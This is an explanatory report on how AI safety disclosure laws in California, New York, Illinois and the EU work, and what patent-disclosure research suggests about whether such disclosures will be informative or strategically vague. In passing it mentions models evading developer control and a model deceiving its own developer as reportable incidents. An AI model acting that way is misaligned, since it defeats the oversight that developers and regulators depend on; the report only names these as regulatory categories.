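# Will mandated AI safety disclosures be informative or strategically vague?

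## What must AI developers disclose about safety, and who checks it?

AI safety disclosures are documents in which the companies that build the most capable AI models describe the models' dangers and what they do about them. Developers first published these documents voluntarily, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require some of them or soon will. Each law creates a disclosure duty, which is a legal obligation to publish information or file it with an authority. The duties concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge.

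Disclosure duties are much older than AI. Patent law, for example, requires inventors to explain their inventions in return for a temporary monopoly, but many inventors explain little in their patents. Firms can often meet a disclosure duty while revealing or committing to almost nothing, which this report calls strategic vagueness. The laws on AI safety disclosure leave developers a good deal of room to do the same, and this will partly determine whether they do.

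### The documents, and what makes them informative

The main safety disclosures are safety frameworks, model cards and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks from its models. It usually names the dangerous abilities the developer is worried about, the threshold of ability at which the developer will act, and the safeguards it will then add. A model card is published with a particular model and states the model's uses, limits and test results. Longer model cards are often called "system cards". A developer files an incident report with an authority after something has gone wrong.

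A disclosure is informative if a competent reader learns something from it that changes a judgement or decision, and if evidence could show it to be false. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. In its model card, the developer might write a vague sentence: "We evaluated the model extensively for biological risk and are confident that it remains within acceptable limits." Or it might write an informative one: "The 20 novices who used the model got 31% of the steps right, the 20 who worked without it got 24%, and our framework bars release at 40%."

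Both sentences could honestly describe the same test. The first is almost impossible to contradict without proof that no test took place, because the developer alone decides what "extensively" and "acceptable" mean. Critics of the second can repeat the test, object that 20 people are too few to tell 31% from 24%, or point out that the next model may well cross the threshold.

A statement can also be checkable but useless for judging safety. For example, a model's release date can be verified, but it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous.

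### California: the developer sets the standard

The first of the American laws is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to frontier developers, meaning those who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

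A model below the computing threshold needs no transparency report, however capable it is, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is below it. The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

These disclosures all concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer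 or user. A model that harmed thousands of people one at a time would fall outside the definition.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards for models that reach them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company before its release. The requirement is weakly worded, because the framework must only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. On a plain reading, a developer that seldom uses outside assessors could satisfy that item by stating that it seldom uses them.

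SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, though a model card with the same information will do. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. The law is more specific about routine product details than about these more important safety findings. For example, developers need only provide a "summary" of the results of a test for bioweapons assistance, and the law doesn't specify its length or content.

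SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own standards. It does not specify how much danger is too much, which tests a developer must run, or which safeguards are enough. A developer violates the law if it fails to comply with its own framework. It also violates the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

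How easily the state can prove a breach depends on how specific the developer's framework is. If the framework bars release above a score of 40% on a named test, the state only has to show that a released model scored higher. If it promises "appropriate safeguards", the state has to argue about what is appropriate. The developer can also lower its standards without anyone's approval and then truthfully report that it meets them, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

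John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that lawmakers should begin with mandated transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. If a legislature had written a particular test into law in 2025, that test might well have been useless a year later. This is a good reason to let developers choose their tests, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from disclosing which test they chose and what score would stop a release.

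### What California keeps confidential, and who checks

The public never sees some of the most interesting material. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must also report "critical safety incidents", four categories of event that range from catastrophe to a model deceiving its own developer, within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public gets a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents.

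Developers may also redact parts of the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not set up a routine review of whether redactions are justified.

SB 53 also does not require an audit. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send, but it has no duty to read the frameworks or transparency reports, which developers post on their own websites. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold face no civil penalty under SB 53, even though they too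 must publish the basic report, disclose incidents and refrain from false statements.

Employee reports are the closest thing to a check on whether developers' disclosures are true. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees in safety roles who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These employees are the most likely to know that a published claim is untrue, but the check depends on one of them being willing to report it.

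### New York and Illinois: the same text, with additions

The later New York and Illinois laws copy California's definitions and most of its wording. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as a set that appears to be deliberately coordinated, in which California requires transparency, New York adds an oversight office and Illinois adds an audit. Much of what all three require was already common practice. The California Legislature found that the major developers published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also finds an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

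The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework it requires covers the same ten topics as SB 53's, but must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This wording may matter because the Attorney General could argue that a vague framework is itself a violation. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

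New York's larger departure is a permanent office, funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. Every two years, these developers must file a statement with the office listing their owners, addresses and contacts, but the statement does not cover safety. The office can also write rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider further reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore demand more specific disclosures without passing a new law. However, the act requires no audit and, unlike California's and Illinois's laws, has no section protecting whistleblowers.

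Unlike the other two, Illinois requires an outside check. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, identifies it as the first US law to require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent compliance audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later.

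The developer picks the auditor and may pay it, though the fee cannot depend on the result and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy.

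The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's disclosure section, including the duty to follow its own framework. That section also bans false statements, so the audit arguably covers whether the published claims are true, which would be a real improvement over California. The audit does not cover whether the framework is any good, so a developer with an undemanding one could pass every year.

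### The European Union: a report to the regulator before release

In the EU, the binding law is the AI Act, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way to comply with it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, led the drafting of the Code's safety and security commitments. A company may instead show by other means that it meets the Act. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

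A company that signs the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report must explain how the company identified, analysed and mitigated "systemic risks", the EU's term for the gravest dangers. The company must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

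The main reader is therefore an official with the power to follow up. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date when the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect, and 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, when the Commission may request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. A regulator that can demand access to the model has less need to trust the summary, but it can choose whether to use that power.

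| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | AI Act rules 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that choose to sign |
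| Prescribed content | Ten topics, standards left to the developer | Ten topics "in detail"; office may add requirements | Ten topics; risk summaries in machine-readable form | Identification, analysis and mitigation of systemic risks |
| Who receives it | Public: framework, transparency report. State, in confidence: incidents, internal-use risk | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report for the public | AI Office: model report, serious incidents |
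| Outside check | No audit | No audit | Yearly audit | Commission may request information and model access |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | European Commission |

Under the dates set in the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in effect in December 2026. New York's first public summary of incidents is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The first audits under the Illinois act cannot appear before 2028, so for now a reader who wants to know whether a California disclosure is true has to rely on the developer, a whistleblower, or what outsiders can learn by testing the model.

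## How much do patents teach their readers?

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention until 20 years after the patent application. In exchange, the inventor must explain the invention publicly, an arrangement lawyers call the patent bargain. Anyone can study the explanation once the patent office publishes it, and can use the invention once the patent expires.

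The public gains most from patent disclosure when it is hard to tell from a product how it was made. *Patenting the Unexplained* (Seymore 2019) gives the examples of complex molecules and industrial processes, which competitors cannot easily reverse engineer. Without the offer of a patent, inventors might keep them secret forever. A frontier AI model is similar, because outsiders who examine it can't learn most of what its developer knows about its dangers.

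US patent law requires applicants to describe the invention, and how to make and use it, "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a person skilled in the field to make and use it. Courts find two main duties in this requirement. Under the written description duty, the text must have enough detail to show that the applicant possessed the claimed invention. Under the enablement duty, it must teach a skilled person to make and use the invention without "undue experimentation".

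The word "undue" is open to interpretation. Suppose a patent on a battery coating omits the temperature at which the coating sets. The patent is probably still enabling if any competent engineer could find the right temperature in an afternoon, but probably not if the search would take a year. Courts weigh eight factors in such cases, including how much guidance the patent gives, whether it contains working examples, how predictable the field is, and how much experimentation the reader would still have to do.

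On paper, the patent disclosure duty is stricter than anything in the American AI laws. Patent law requires exact terms, specifies a reader who must be able to act on them, and has an official examine the document before a patent is granted. If inventors can satisfy this duty while teaching little, a looser one is unlikely to produce informative disclosures by its wording alone.

Critics of patents often treat three different complaints as one. A patent may be hard to read, so that finding the information in it takes time. It may be incomplete, so that an engineer could not reproduce the invention from it. Or it may be useless, so that nobody does anything differently after reading it. These faults can occur separately. A badly written patent can contain the full recipe, and a clear one that omits a crucial temperature can still show an engineer that a rival has switched materials. Most studies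 of patent disclosure measure only one of these faults, so it is easy to overstate their findings by applying them to the other two.

### Hard to read

*Linguistic metrics for patent disclosure* (Kong, Dulleck and colleagues, 2023) measured the readability of 40,949 US patent applications from 2000 to 2019 in nanotechnology, thermoelectric and photoelectric cells, and battery charging. It set aside the claims, which are the formal statements of what a patent covers, and scored the technical descriptions on 64 measures of language. Some were familiar formulas based on the length of words and sentences. Others counted features such as dependent clauses, or how often sentences shared the same nouns. The study then used a statistical technique to combine the 64 scores into a single index.

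On that index, corporate applications were 0.42 standard deviations harder to read than university ones, a real but modest gap. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen corporate application would be harder to read than a randomly chosen university one about six times in ten. University applications are also hard to read. By one common formula, they require an average of 22 years of education, roughly a doctorate, and corporate applications require about 1.4 years more.

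The gap in readability may exist because companies and universities invent different things, some of which are harder to describe. Kong and colleagues therefore compared applications in the same narrow technical class, then applications by the same patent attorney, then applications that cited the same earlier patents. The gap stayed between 0.39 and 0.45 throughout. It was much wider among the 100 most frequent applicants (0.66) than among everyone else (0.25). Companies' applications seem to get harder to read with practice and universities' easier, as one would expect if both were writing that way on purpose. Kong and colleagues also offer another explanation, that young companies often hope for a buyer and so have reasons to be clear.

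Companies that make money by licensing their patents are an exception, since a customer has to understand an invention before paying for it. Descriptions from Qualcomm, HP and IBM, which license heavily, required about 2.6 fewer years of education to read than those of other companies. They also scored as easier to read on the combined index, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Patents belonging to Intellectual Ventures, whose business is licensing, were 0.37 standard deviations easier to read than similar patents.

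A practising patent attorney suggested to Kong and colleagues that companies might hide the best version of an invention in a long list of inferior ones. US law requires inventors to include the best version they know of, but not to say which one it is. Descriptions with more examples were harder to read, and corporate ones contained slightly more examples, 26 on average against 24. But accounting for the number of examples only reduced the readability gap between companies and universities from 0.42 to 0.41, so although some drafters may well use this tactic, it explains almost none of the difference.

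Kong and colleagues tested whether patents that are harder to read also disclose less. They asked 18 engineering researchers, mostly doctoral students, to rate 96 patents for readability and technical disclosure, with three readers for each patent. The two ratings were only moderately correlated (0.48). Standard readability formulas predicted how readable the readers found a patent, but not how much they thought it disclosed. Some measures of shared nouns and word stems predicted the disclosure ratings better. The test was small, and only two of the 18 readers spoke English as a first language. The study is strong evidence that corporate patents are harder to read, but only weak evidence that they are less complete.

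This study does not prove that companies hide their inventions. Kong and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that universities disclose more than companies, and they treated the gap in readability as a sign that their measures were picking up disclosure. They are open about this, and it is a reasonable way to try out a new measure, but using the same gap to prove the assumption would be circular.

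If universities do not disclose more than companies, the gap between their patents is only a difference in prose style. It could have an innocent cause, because university patents often contain passages pasted from academic papers, which reviewers and editors have already tidied up. A university could then write more clearly than a company while leaving out just as much. It could even leave out more, since universities are badly placed to detect and sue imitators and so have their own reason to hold back. The comparison with licensing companies would not settle whether universities disclose more, because it rests on a similar assumption about who wants to be understood. The student ratings would still count, because they don't depend on assuming that universities disclose more, but they are the weakest part of the evidence.

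Grading AI model cards with a readability formula would run into the same problem. The sentence "We take biological risk very seriously" could score well even though it tells readers little about the risk.

Patents can be vague without being difficult to read. In *How much do U.S. patents disclose?*, Arinas studied the language of 1,001 US patents and found them essentially vague. Arinas argues that drafters typically use several kinds of vagueness to conceal information that might help competitors claim alternative inventions. The analysis covers verbs of possibility, adjectives ending in "-ble", and appeals to what the skilled reader already knows. A drafter who combined all three might write that "the mixture may be heated to a suitable temperature by known means". The wording is simple, but it doesn't tell the reader what temperature to use.

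Whether the sentence is also incomplete depends on the reader, because an experienced chemist may know what temperature is suitable. The motive is hard to establish from wording alone, because a drafter who wants to conceal information and one who wants the patent to cover more can write exactly the same sentence. An inventor who specified 80 degrees, for example, might struggle to stop a competitor who used 95. Chien reaches a similar conclusion about the patents themselves, though not about the motive, in *Contextualizing Patent Disclosure*: the average patent is full of legalese and vague language, and patents teach poorly.

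### Incomplete, and sometimes imaginary

A patent can also clearly describe something that never happened. Inventors in chemistry and biology usually support their patents with experiments, and US law allows them to include experiments that nobody has performed, which lawyers call "prophetic examples". Freilich's *Prophetic Patents* quotes one about a 67-year-old man with pancreatic cancer who takes a plant extract for three years, after which his tumour shrinks. The patient did not exist, and real experiments have found the compound to be extremely toxic.

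The Patent Office and the federal courts both explicitly permit prophetic examples, which describe experiments that have not been run. They treat these examples as equivalent to real data and presume that the experiments would work as written. An inventor has to explain how to make and use an invention but does not have to have built it, so a plausible plan can satisfy the duty as well as a result can. To warn readers, the Patent Office requires only that drafters describe real experiments in the past tense and imaginary ones in the present or future.

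Freilich used this rule to count prophetic examples, sorting about 12.3 million examples by tense. They came from 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology published between 1976 and 2017. At least 17% of the examples were prophetic, and at least 24% of the patents with examples had at least one prophetic one. The count would have missed any imaginary experiment that a drafter wrongly put in the past tense.

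Patents use verb tense to distinguish prophetic examples, which are experiments that have not been carried out, from real ones, but scientists mostly miss the distinction. When Freilich checked how scientific articles cited prophetic examples, 99% of the citations treated the experiment as work that had been done. Some of those scientists may have known better and cited carelessly, but their own readers would be misled either way. The drafters had fully complied with the law, yet the verb tense informed patent lawyers rather than the scientists whom the disclosure is supposed to teach.

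Freilich found little sign that prophetic examples help inventors file earlier or claim more, although there are decent reasons to expect it. Real experiments are slow and expensive, so imaginary ones might help, especially at small companies. But patents with more prophetic examples were narrower, there was no evidence that inventors had filed them earlier, and small companies used such examples less than large ones did. These are only correlations, and a weak invention could easily lead to both narrow claims and imaginary experiments. The harm is easier to see. An imaginary experiment can make it difficult for a later inventor to get a patent in the same area, even if the experiment was wrong and the later inventor was the first to make something that worked.

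A patent with prophetic examples is incomplete in an unusual way, since it may give the full recipe and lack only the evidence. AI safety disclosures invite the same confusion between a plan and a result, and a model card could easily blur the two without stating anything false. For example, "We test our models for help with biological weapons before release" describes a policy, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the developer has tested this particular model.

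Other patents lack an explanation because the inventor doesn't have one. Seymore imagines a researcher who discovers that penicillin cures stomach ulcers. The researcher can state the right dose and supply data from real patients, but has no idea why the treatment works or which bacteria, if any, it kills. The dose and data would be enough for a patent, because applicants have to explain how to make and use an invention but not why it works. The public gets what Seymore calls a "cookbook recipe". Other researchers would have to discover the mechanism for themselves, and they might need the patent holder's permission to run the experiments.

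This argument is about legal doctrine and doesn't show how many patents are like this. But stricter enforcement could not fix the problem, because an inventor who omits the mechanism has broken no rule. The rule is also partly justified, because inventors may not know why their inventions work. Doctors first reported treating ulcers with penicillin in 1951, when most scientists believed that the stomach was sterile. If the law had demanded an explanation, an inventor would have had to admit ignorance or make one up. AI developers are often in a similar position. They can report what a model did in a test without knowing why it did it, so a disclosure duty can't make them explain it.

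Patent examiners could in principle catch the worst of these disclosures, but they and the courts largely overlook whether a patent's teaching is usable or scientifically credible (Ouellette and Reinecke, 2026). *Examining Patent Disclosures*, which draws on interviews, public records, and decisions by examiners and courts, found that both concentrate overwhelmingly on whether an invention is new. When examiners or courts do object to a disclosure, it is usually because the applicant has offered no support at all for part of the claim. Scientific peer reviewers, by contrast, routinely question the support itself, for example by finding flaws in the method or data analysis.

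Freilich's article gives the example of the stem cell researcher Hwang Woo-Suk. The journal Science retracted his team's paper on cloning human embryos because the team had faked the data, but almost ten years later he received a US patent on the technique. More recently, researchers asked AI systems to write the technical descriptions for patents, and the systems produced text that looked credible but was wrong or speculative. According to Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the results were often good enough for examiners' current level of scrutiny. Many defective disclosures therefore probably get through, though this finding doesn't show how many.

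### Useful all the same

Some researchers read patents and learn from them, although many legal scholars have concluded that they do neither. *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?* (Ouellette, 2012) reports a survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers. According to Ouellette's later summary for the patent news site IPWatchdog, about 64% had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific rather than legal reasons, 60% had found something technically useful. However, only 38% of all the patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible.

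These answers suggest that a patent can be useful even when it is incomplete. Respondents described learning how others had approached a problem, avoiding routes already tried, and finding sample-preparation recipes that no journal had published. Ouellette and some former colleagues in nanotechnology also reviewed particular patents. They found useful technical information missing from the scientific literature, but many of the patents lacked details they would have needed to reproduce the invention.

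One respondent trusted patents more than scientific papers, saying that academics purposely leave out essential steps. This is a single opinion, but it conflicts with the assumption that universities disclose more than companies.

The survey has limits. People who care about patents are more likely to answer questions about them, and finding "useful" information is not a high bar. Only three of the 211 seemed to avoid patents because a court may punish a company more severely for infringing a patent it knew about, which is a popular theory of why researchers don't read them. But people who were following a lawyer's advice not to read patents might not admit it. Still, the results fit with a 1994 survey of research managers at manufacturing companies. About half of the American managers called patents a moderately or very important source of information for a recent project, compared with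 62% for scientific publications.

A change in the law let economists study what inventors do as well as what they say. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, which in 2000 took about three and a half years on average. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, it began to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to warn that this would stifle the flow of inventions.

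In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) paired each of 316,563 US applications from around the time of the change with a European application for the same invention. The European applications served as a control because the European office had always published after 18 months. If the inventions had become more important, both applications in a pair should have attracted more attention. Later patents cited the US applications 14.7% more over ten years, with no matching fall for the European ones, and the citations began sooner.

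Hegde and colleagues also found signs that inventors were using what they read. Patents that would once have been nearly identical became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were finding out about rival projects in time to do something else. Lück, Balsmeier and Seliger (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, used three tests and also found that earlier disclosure reduces duplicated research. The Nobel laureates' fears do not seem to have come true. The companies that the law affected most raised their research spending, by 4% for roughly every 16 months of earlier disclosure. Across all US patents, the law brought disclosure forward by about 1.5 years on average, according to the version that Hegde and colleagues published in 2023.

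Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, used the same law but a different comparison. They looked at 160,232 inventions whose owners applied for US patents in the year before or after the change took effect, reasoning that applications from just before and just after that date should otherwise be alike. Publishing a year earlier raised later citations by 11% to 19%, depending on when they started counting citations.

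They found that after early publication, citations from patents in the most closely related technologies rose by 9%, while those from the most distant ones did not detectably change. Citations in patents handled by specialist law firms rose about twice as much as those in other patents. Early publication mainly helped people who already knew the field or had paid someone to search it. The same may well be true of AI safety disclosures, whose most capable readers are rival developers, professional evaluators and a few regulators. The disclosures could still be useful, because a regulator who learns something from them can act on behalf of people who never read them.

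Citations are an imperfect sign of learning, because patent examiners add many of them and inventors may never have seen the patents in question. Baruffaldi and Simeth repeated their analysis using only the citations that applicants had supplied, and got consistent results. The law also increased American citations to inventions that foreign offices had already been publishing after 18 months. Anyone could have read about those inventions already, so part of the gain must have come from putting the information where American inventors and examiners were used to looking. All three groups of researchers relied on the same change to one country's law, so their studies are less independent than they look.

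These studies have a more important limitation as evidence about vagueness. The law changed the date on which the public could read patent applications but didn't change their contents. As Kong and colleagues point out, inventors may have been responding to the details in the applications, or just to the news that the applications existed. For example, a battery company that discovers a competitor's application for a sodium battery has learned something valuable before it reads the details.

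The studies are therefore good evidence that patents have some use, but they can't show that the explanations in patents are any good. This limit matters a great deal for AI because California requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework. Readers learn something from the fact that a patent application exists, since filing is voluntary, but they can learn from a mandatory framework only through what the developer chose to put in it.

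## Does enforcement change what patentees reveal?

To test whether enforcement makes patents more informative, we need to compare similar inventors who faced different pressure to explain their inventions. Patent law allows several such comparisons. Examiners differ in how strictly they apply the disclosure rules. Japan introduced a new disclosure duty in 2002 with hardly any penalty for breaking it, and the US Congress removed the penalty for breaking another in 2011. Courts also sometimes cancel patents that disclose too little.

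### Strict and lenient examiners

An important invention may both need a longer explanation and lead to many later inventions, as Glaeser and Lang point out in a review of research on innovation and disclosure. Detailed patents would then be followed by more inventions than sketchy ones even if nobody read the explanations, so comparing the two kinds of patent would not show what the detail achieves.

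Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation*, got around this problem by using the way the US Patent Office assigns applications to examiners. An application goes first to an "art unit", a group of examiners who specialise in one technology, and then to one examiner within it. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to studies of this kind, notes that the Patent Office has no standard process for choosing the examiner. It cites Lemley and Sampat, who interviewed examiners and concluded that the choice is effectively random among those working in the unit at the time.

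Suppose two similar battery applications reach the same unit in the same month. One goes to an examiner who often objects to thin descriptions, and the other to one who seldom does. Applicants don't choose their examiners, so across thousands of applications, the inventions that each kind of examiner receives should be equally good on average. Any later difference should therefore come from the examiners.

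Applicants have some influence over which art unit examines their application. Glaeser and Lang quote an advertisement for software that suggests which words to include or omit to steer an application to a more favourable unit. A fair comparison therefore has to be between examiners in the same unit.

Dyer and colleagues found that some patent examiners were more lenient about disclosure than others. The patents these examiners granted had lower-quality disclosures and led to less follow-on innovation. These differences were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they were not necessarily large.

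The finding about quality depends on how the researchers measured it. According to Glaeser and Lang, who both worked on the study, an early version used several measures from accounting research, including one from a 2008 paper by Li. *Patent Obfuscation* (2026) describes Li's approach as a measure of readability, and objects that a patent may be hard to read simply because the technology is complex. Random assignment largely answers that objection, because strict and lenient examiners should receive equally complex inventions. But reader ratings collected by Kong and colleagues suggest that readability is still not a good measure of content. The finding about follow-on innovation is more valuable because it doesn't depend on any measure of language.

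Other factors could explain why lenient examiners' patents led to less innovation. Examiners receive applications at random, but they choose which ones to grant. A lenient examiner may grant patents that a strict one would refuse, and if those inventions are weaker, fewer people will build on them, however well the inventors explain them. An examiner who accepts thin descriptions might also accept broad claims, which could deter competitors from working on similar inventions. Feng and Jaravel's *Crafting IP* reports that examiners affect the value and citations of the patents they grant, and suggests that this is mainly because of how they shape the wording.

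However, comparing strict and lenient examiners misses part of what strictness could achieve. US law forbids applicants to add new technical content after filing, so an objection can make them reword the description, narrow the claims or give up, but it can't make them add a missing detail such as a temperature. If inventors expected every examiner to be strict, they might include the temperature from the start. The comparison can't detect this deterrence because inventors don't know which examiner they will get, so they have no reason to write differently for a strict one.

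Even the strict examiners probably don't check very much. *Examining Patent Disclosures* attributes weak scrutiny to severe time pressure, limited training and poor incentives. The study by Dyer and colleagues is therefore decent evidence that examination improves disclosure, but a poor guide to how much a well-resourced examiner could improve it.

### A duty that lost its penalty

The enablement rule requires a patent to teach a way of making and using the invention, but not the best way. Suppose a battery coating works if it sets at any temperature from 60 to 120 degrees, but lasts twice as long if it sets at 83. A recipe that uses 70 degrees could satisfy the enablement rule. If the inventor knows that 83 degrees works better, the best mode rule requires them to disclose it.

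Until 2011, a court had to invalidate the relevant claims if a lawsuit revealed that the inventor had known of a best mode and withheld it. The America Invents Act, which became law on 16 September 2011, removed that penalty. The statute still requires applicants to disclose the best mode, but a court can no longer invalidate a patent, or refuse to enforce it, because the applicant failed to do so.

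The usual argument for the change was that foreign inventors could lose American patents for breaking a rule that most other countries did not have. An inventor might leave the best mode out of an application at home and then rely on that application's date when applying in the United States. American law honoured the earlier date only if the original application included the best mode. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode*, an essay critical of the change, questions whether many inventors lost patents this way.

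Defenders of the rule reply that inventors can easily hold back information if enablement is the only requirement. Petherbridge and Rantanen, in *In Memoriam Best Mode*, describe an applicant who teaches a workable version of an invention and keeps the most profitable version secret. Competitors would still have to work out that version after the patent expired. The applicant might also patent it later as an improvement and get extra years of protection. Petherbridge and Rantanen also argue that publishing the best version makes similar improvements obvious, and therefore unpatentable, so later inventors have to achieve more to earn a patent.

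*The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* predicts that American lawyers will mostly keep following the best mode rule, although their clients no longer risk anything by breaking it. They learned it in training, often draft from templates with a heading for "the preferred embodiment", and promise when they register to obey the Patent Office's rules. Foreign lawyers have no such habit and little reason to acquire one. If this is right, a professional culture can sustain compliance with a disclosure duty for some time without a penalty, but only among people who already belong to it.

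Neither essay measures what applicants did after 2011, so they offer arguments about the best mode rule's penalties but no evidence of their effect. That effect would be difficult to measure because a researcher would have to know which version of the invention each inventor privately thought was best.

Examiners faced the same difficulty when they tried to enforce the rule. *The Pseudo-Elimination of Best Mode* cites a count by Markham, who found only six decisions by the Patent Office's appeals board from 1981 to 2009 in which an examiner had rejected claims for lacking a best mode. Many rejections never reach the board, so examiners made more than six, but probably not many more. The penalty mattered mainly in lawsuits, where a competitor could demand the inventor's records. A duty to disclose private beliefs is hard to enforce without access to such records, and the same would be true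 of a duty on AI developers to disclose which of a model's dangers worry them most.

### A duty with hardly any penalty

In September 2002, Japan began requiring patent applicants to disclose the "prior art" they knew of, meaning the earlier work an examiner uses to judge whether an invention is new. Applicants often know this work well, but those with weak inventions have a reason to withhold it, since it may show that they have nothing to patent.

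*Applicant Prior Art Disclosure and Examination Performance* (Kadowaki, Nagaoka and Maeda, 2025) describes the Japanese rule as largely formal. Citing a single earlier document was usually enough. An examiner could ask an applicant who cited nothing to correct the omission, and could reject the application if the applicant refused. But poor disclosure was not grounds for cancelling a patent later.

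Applicants responded immediately, often by doing the minimum. The share of applications citing nothing fell from 56% to 9.5%, while the share citing exactly one document doubled from 23% to 46%. Applicants may have added citations only to comply, so Kadowaki and colleagues measured quality separately. They took the documents that the examiner used to judge each application and calculated what share the applicant had already cited. This share rose from about 5% to about 8%. Even after the reform, 70% of applications cited nothing that the examiner used, down from 85%.

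To separate the rule's effect from other changes, Kadowaki and colleagues compared each company's applications in the 11 months before the reform with its applications in the same technology in the 12 months after. They adjusted for signs of an invention's quality, such as later citations. Applicants cited 0.13 more useful documents per application, a rise of 61%, and 0.53 more that the examiner did not use, so the rule added about four unused citations for every useful one. Examiners found slightly fewer documents themselves, but the total number they used rose a little, which suggests that applicants were supplying some that examiners would have missed.

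The benefits were small. Applicants received patents about 25 days sooner, roughly 2% of the usual wait, and their initial claims were about 2% narrower. The share of rejected applicants who appealed fell by 1.9 percentage points from 16.1%. Kadowaki and colleagues also conclude that better disclosure led to fewer challenges to granted patents. The evidence for this is weaker, because such challenges were rare and a direct comparison of before and after the reform showed no clear change.

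Kadowaki and colleagues suggest that such a mild rule had an effect because showing examiners the earlier work helps companies with strong inventions get their patents faster and makes those patents harder for competitors to overturn. Disclosure improved more at companies whose previous patents had attracted many citations. It was also better in pharmaceuticals, where one patent may protect an entire product, than in telecommunications, where a product may depend on many.

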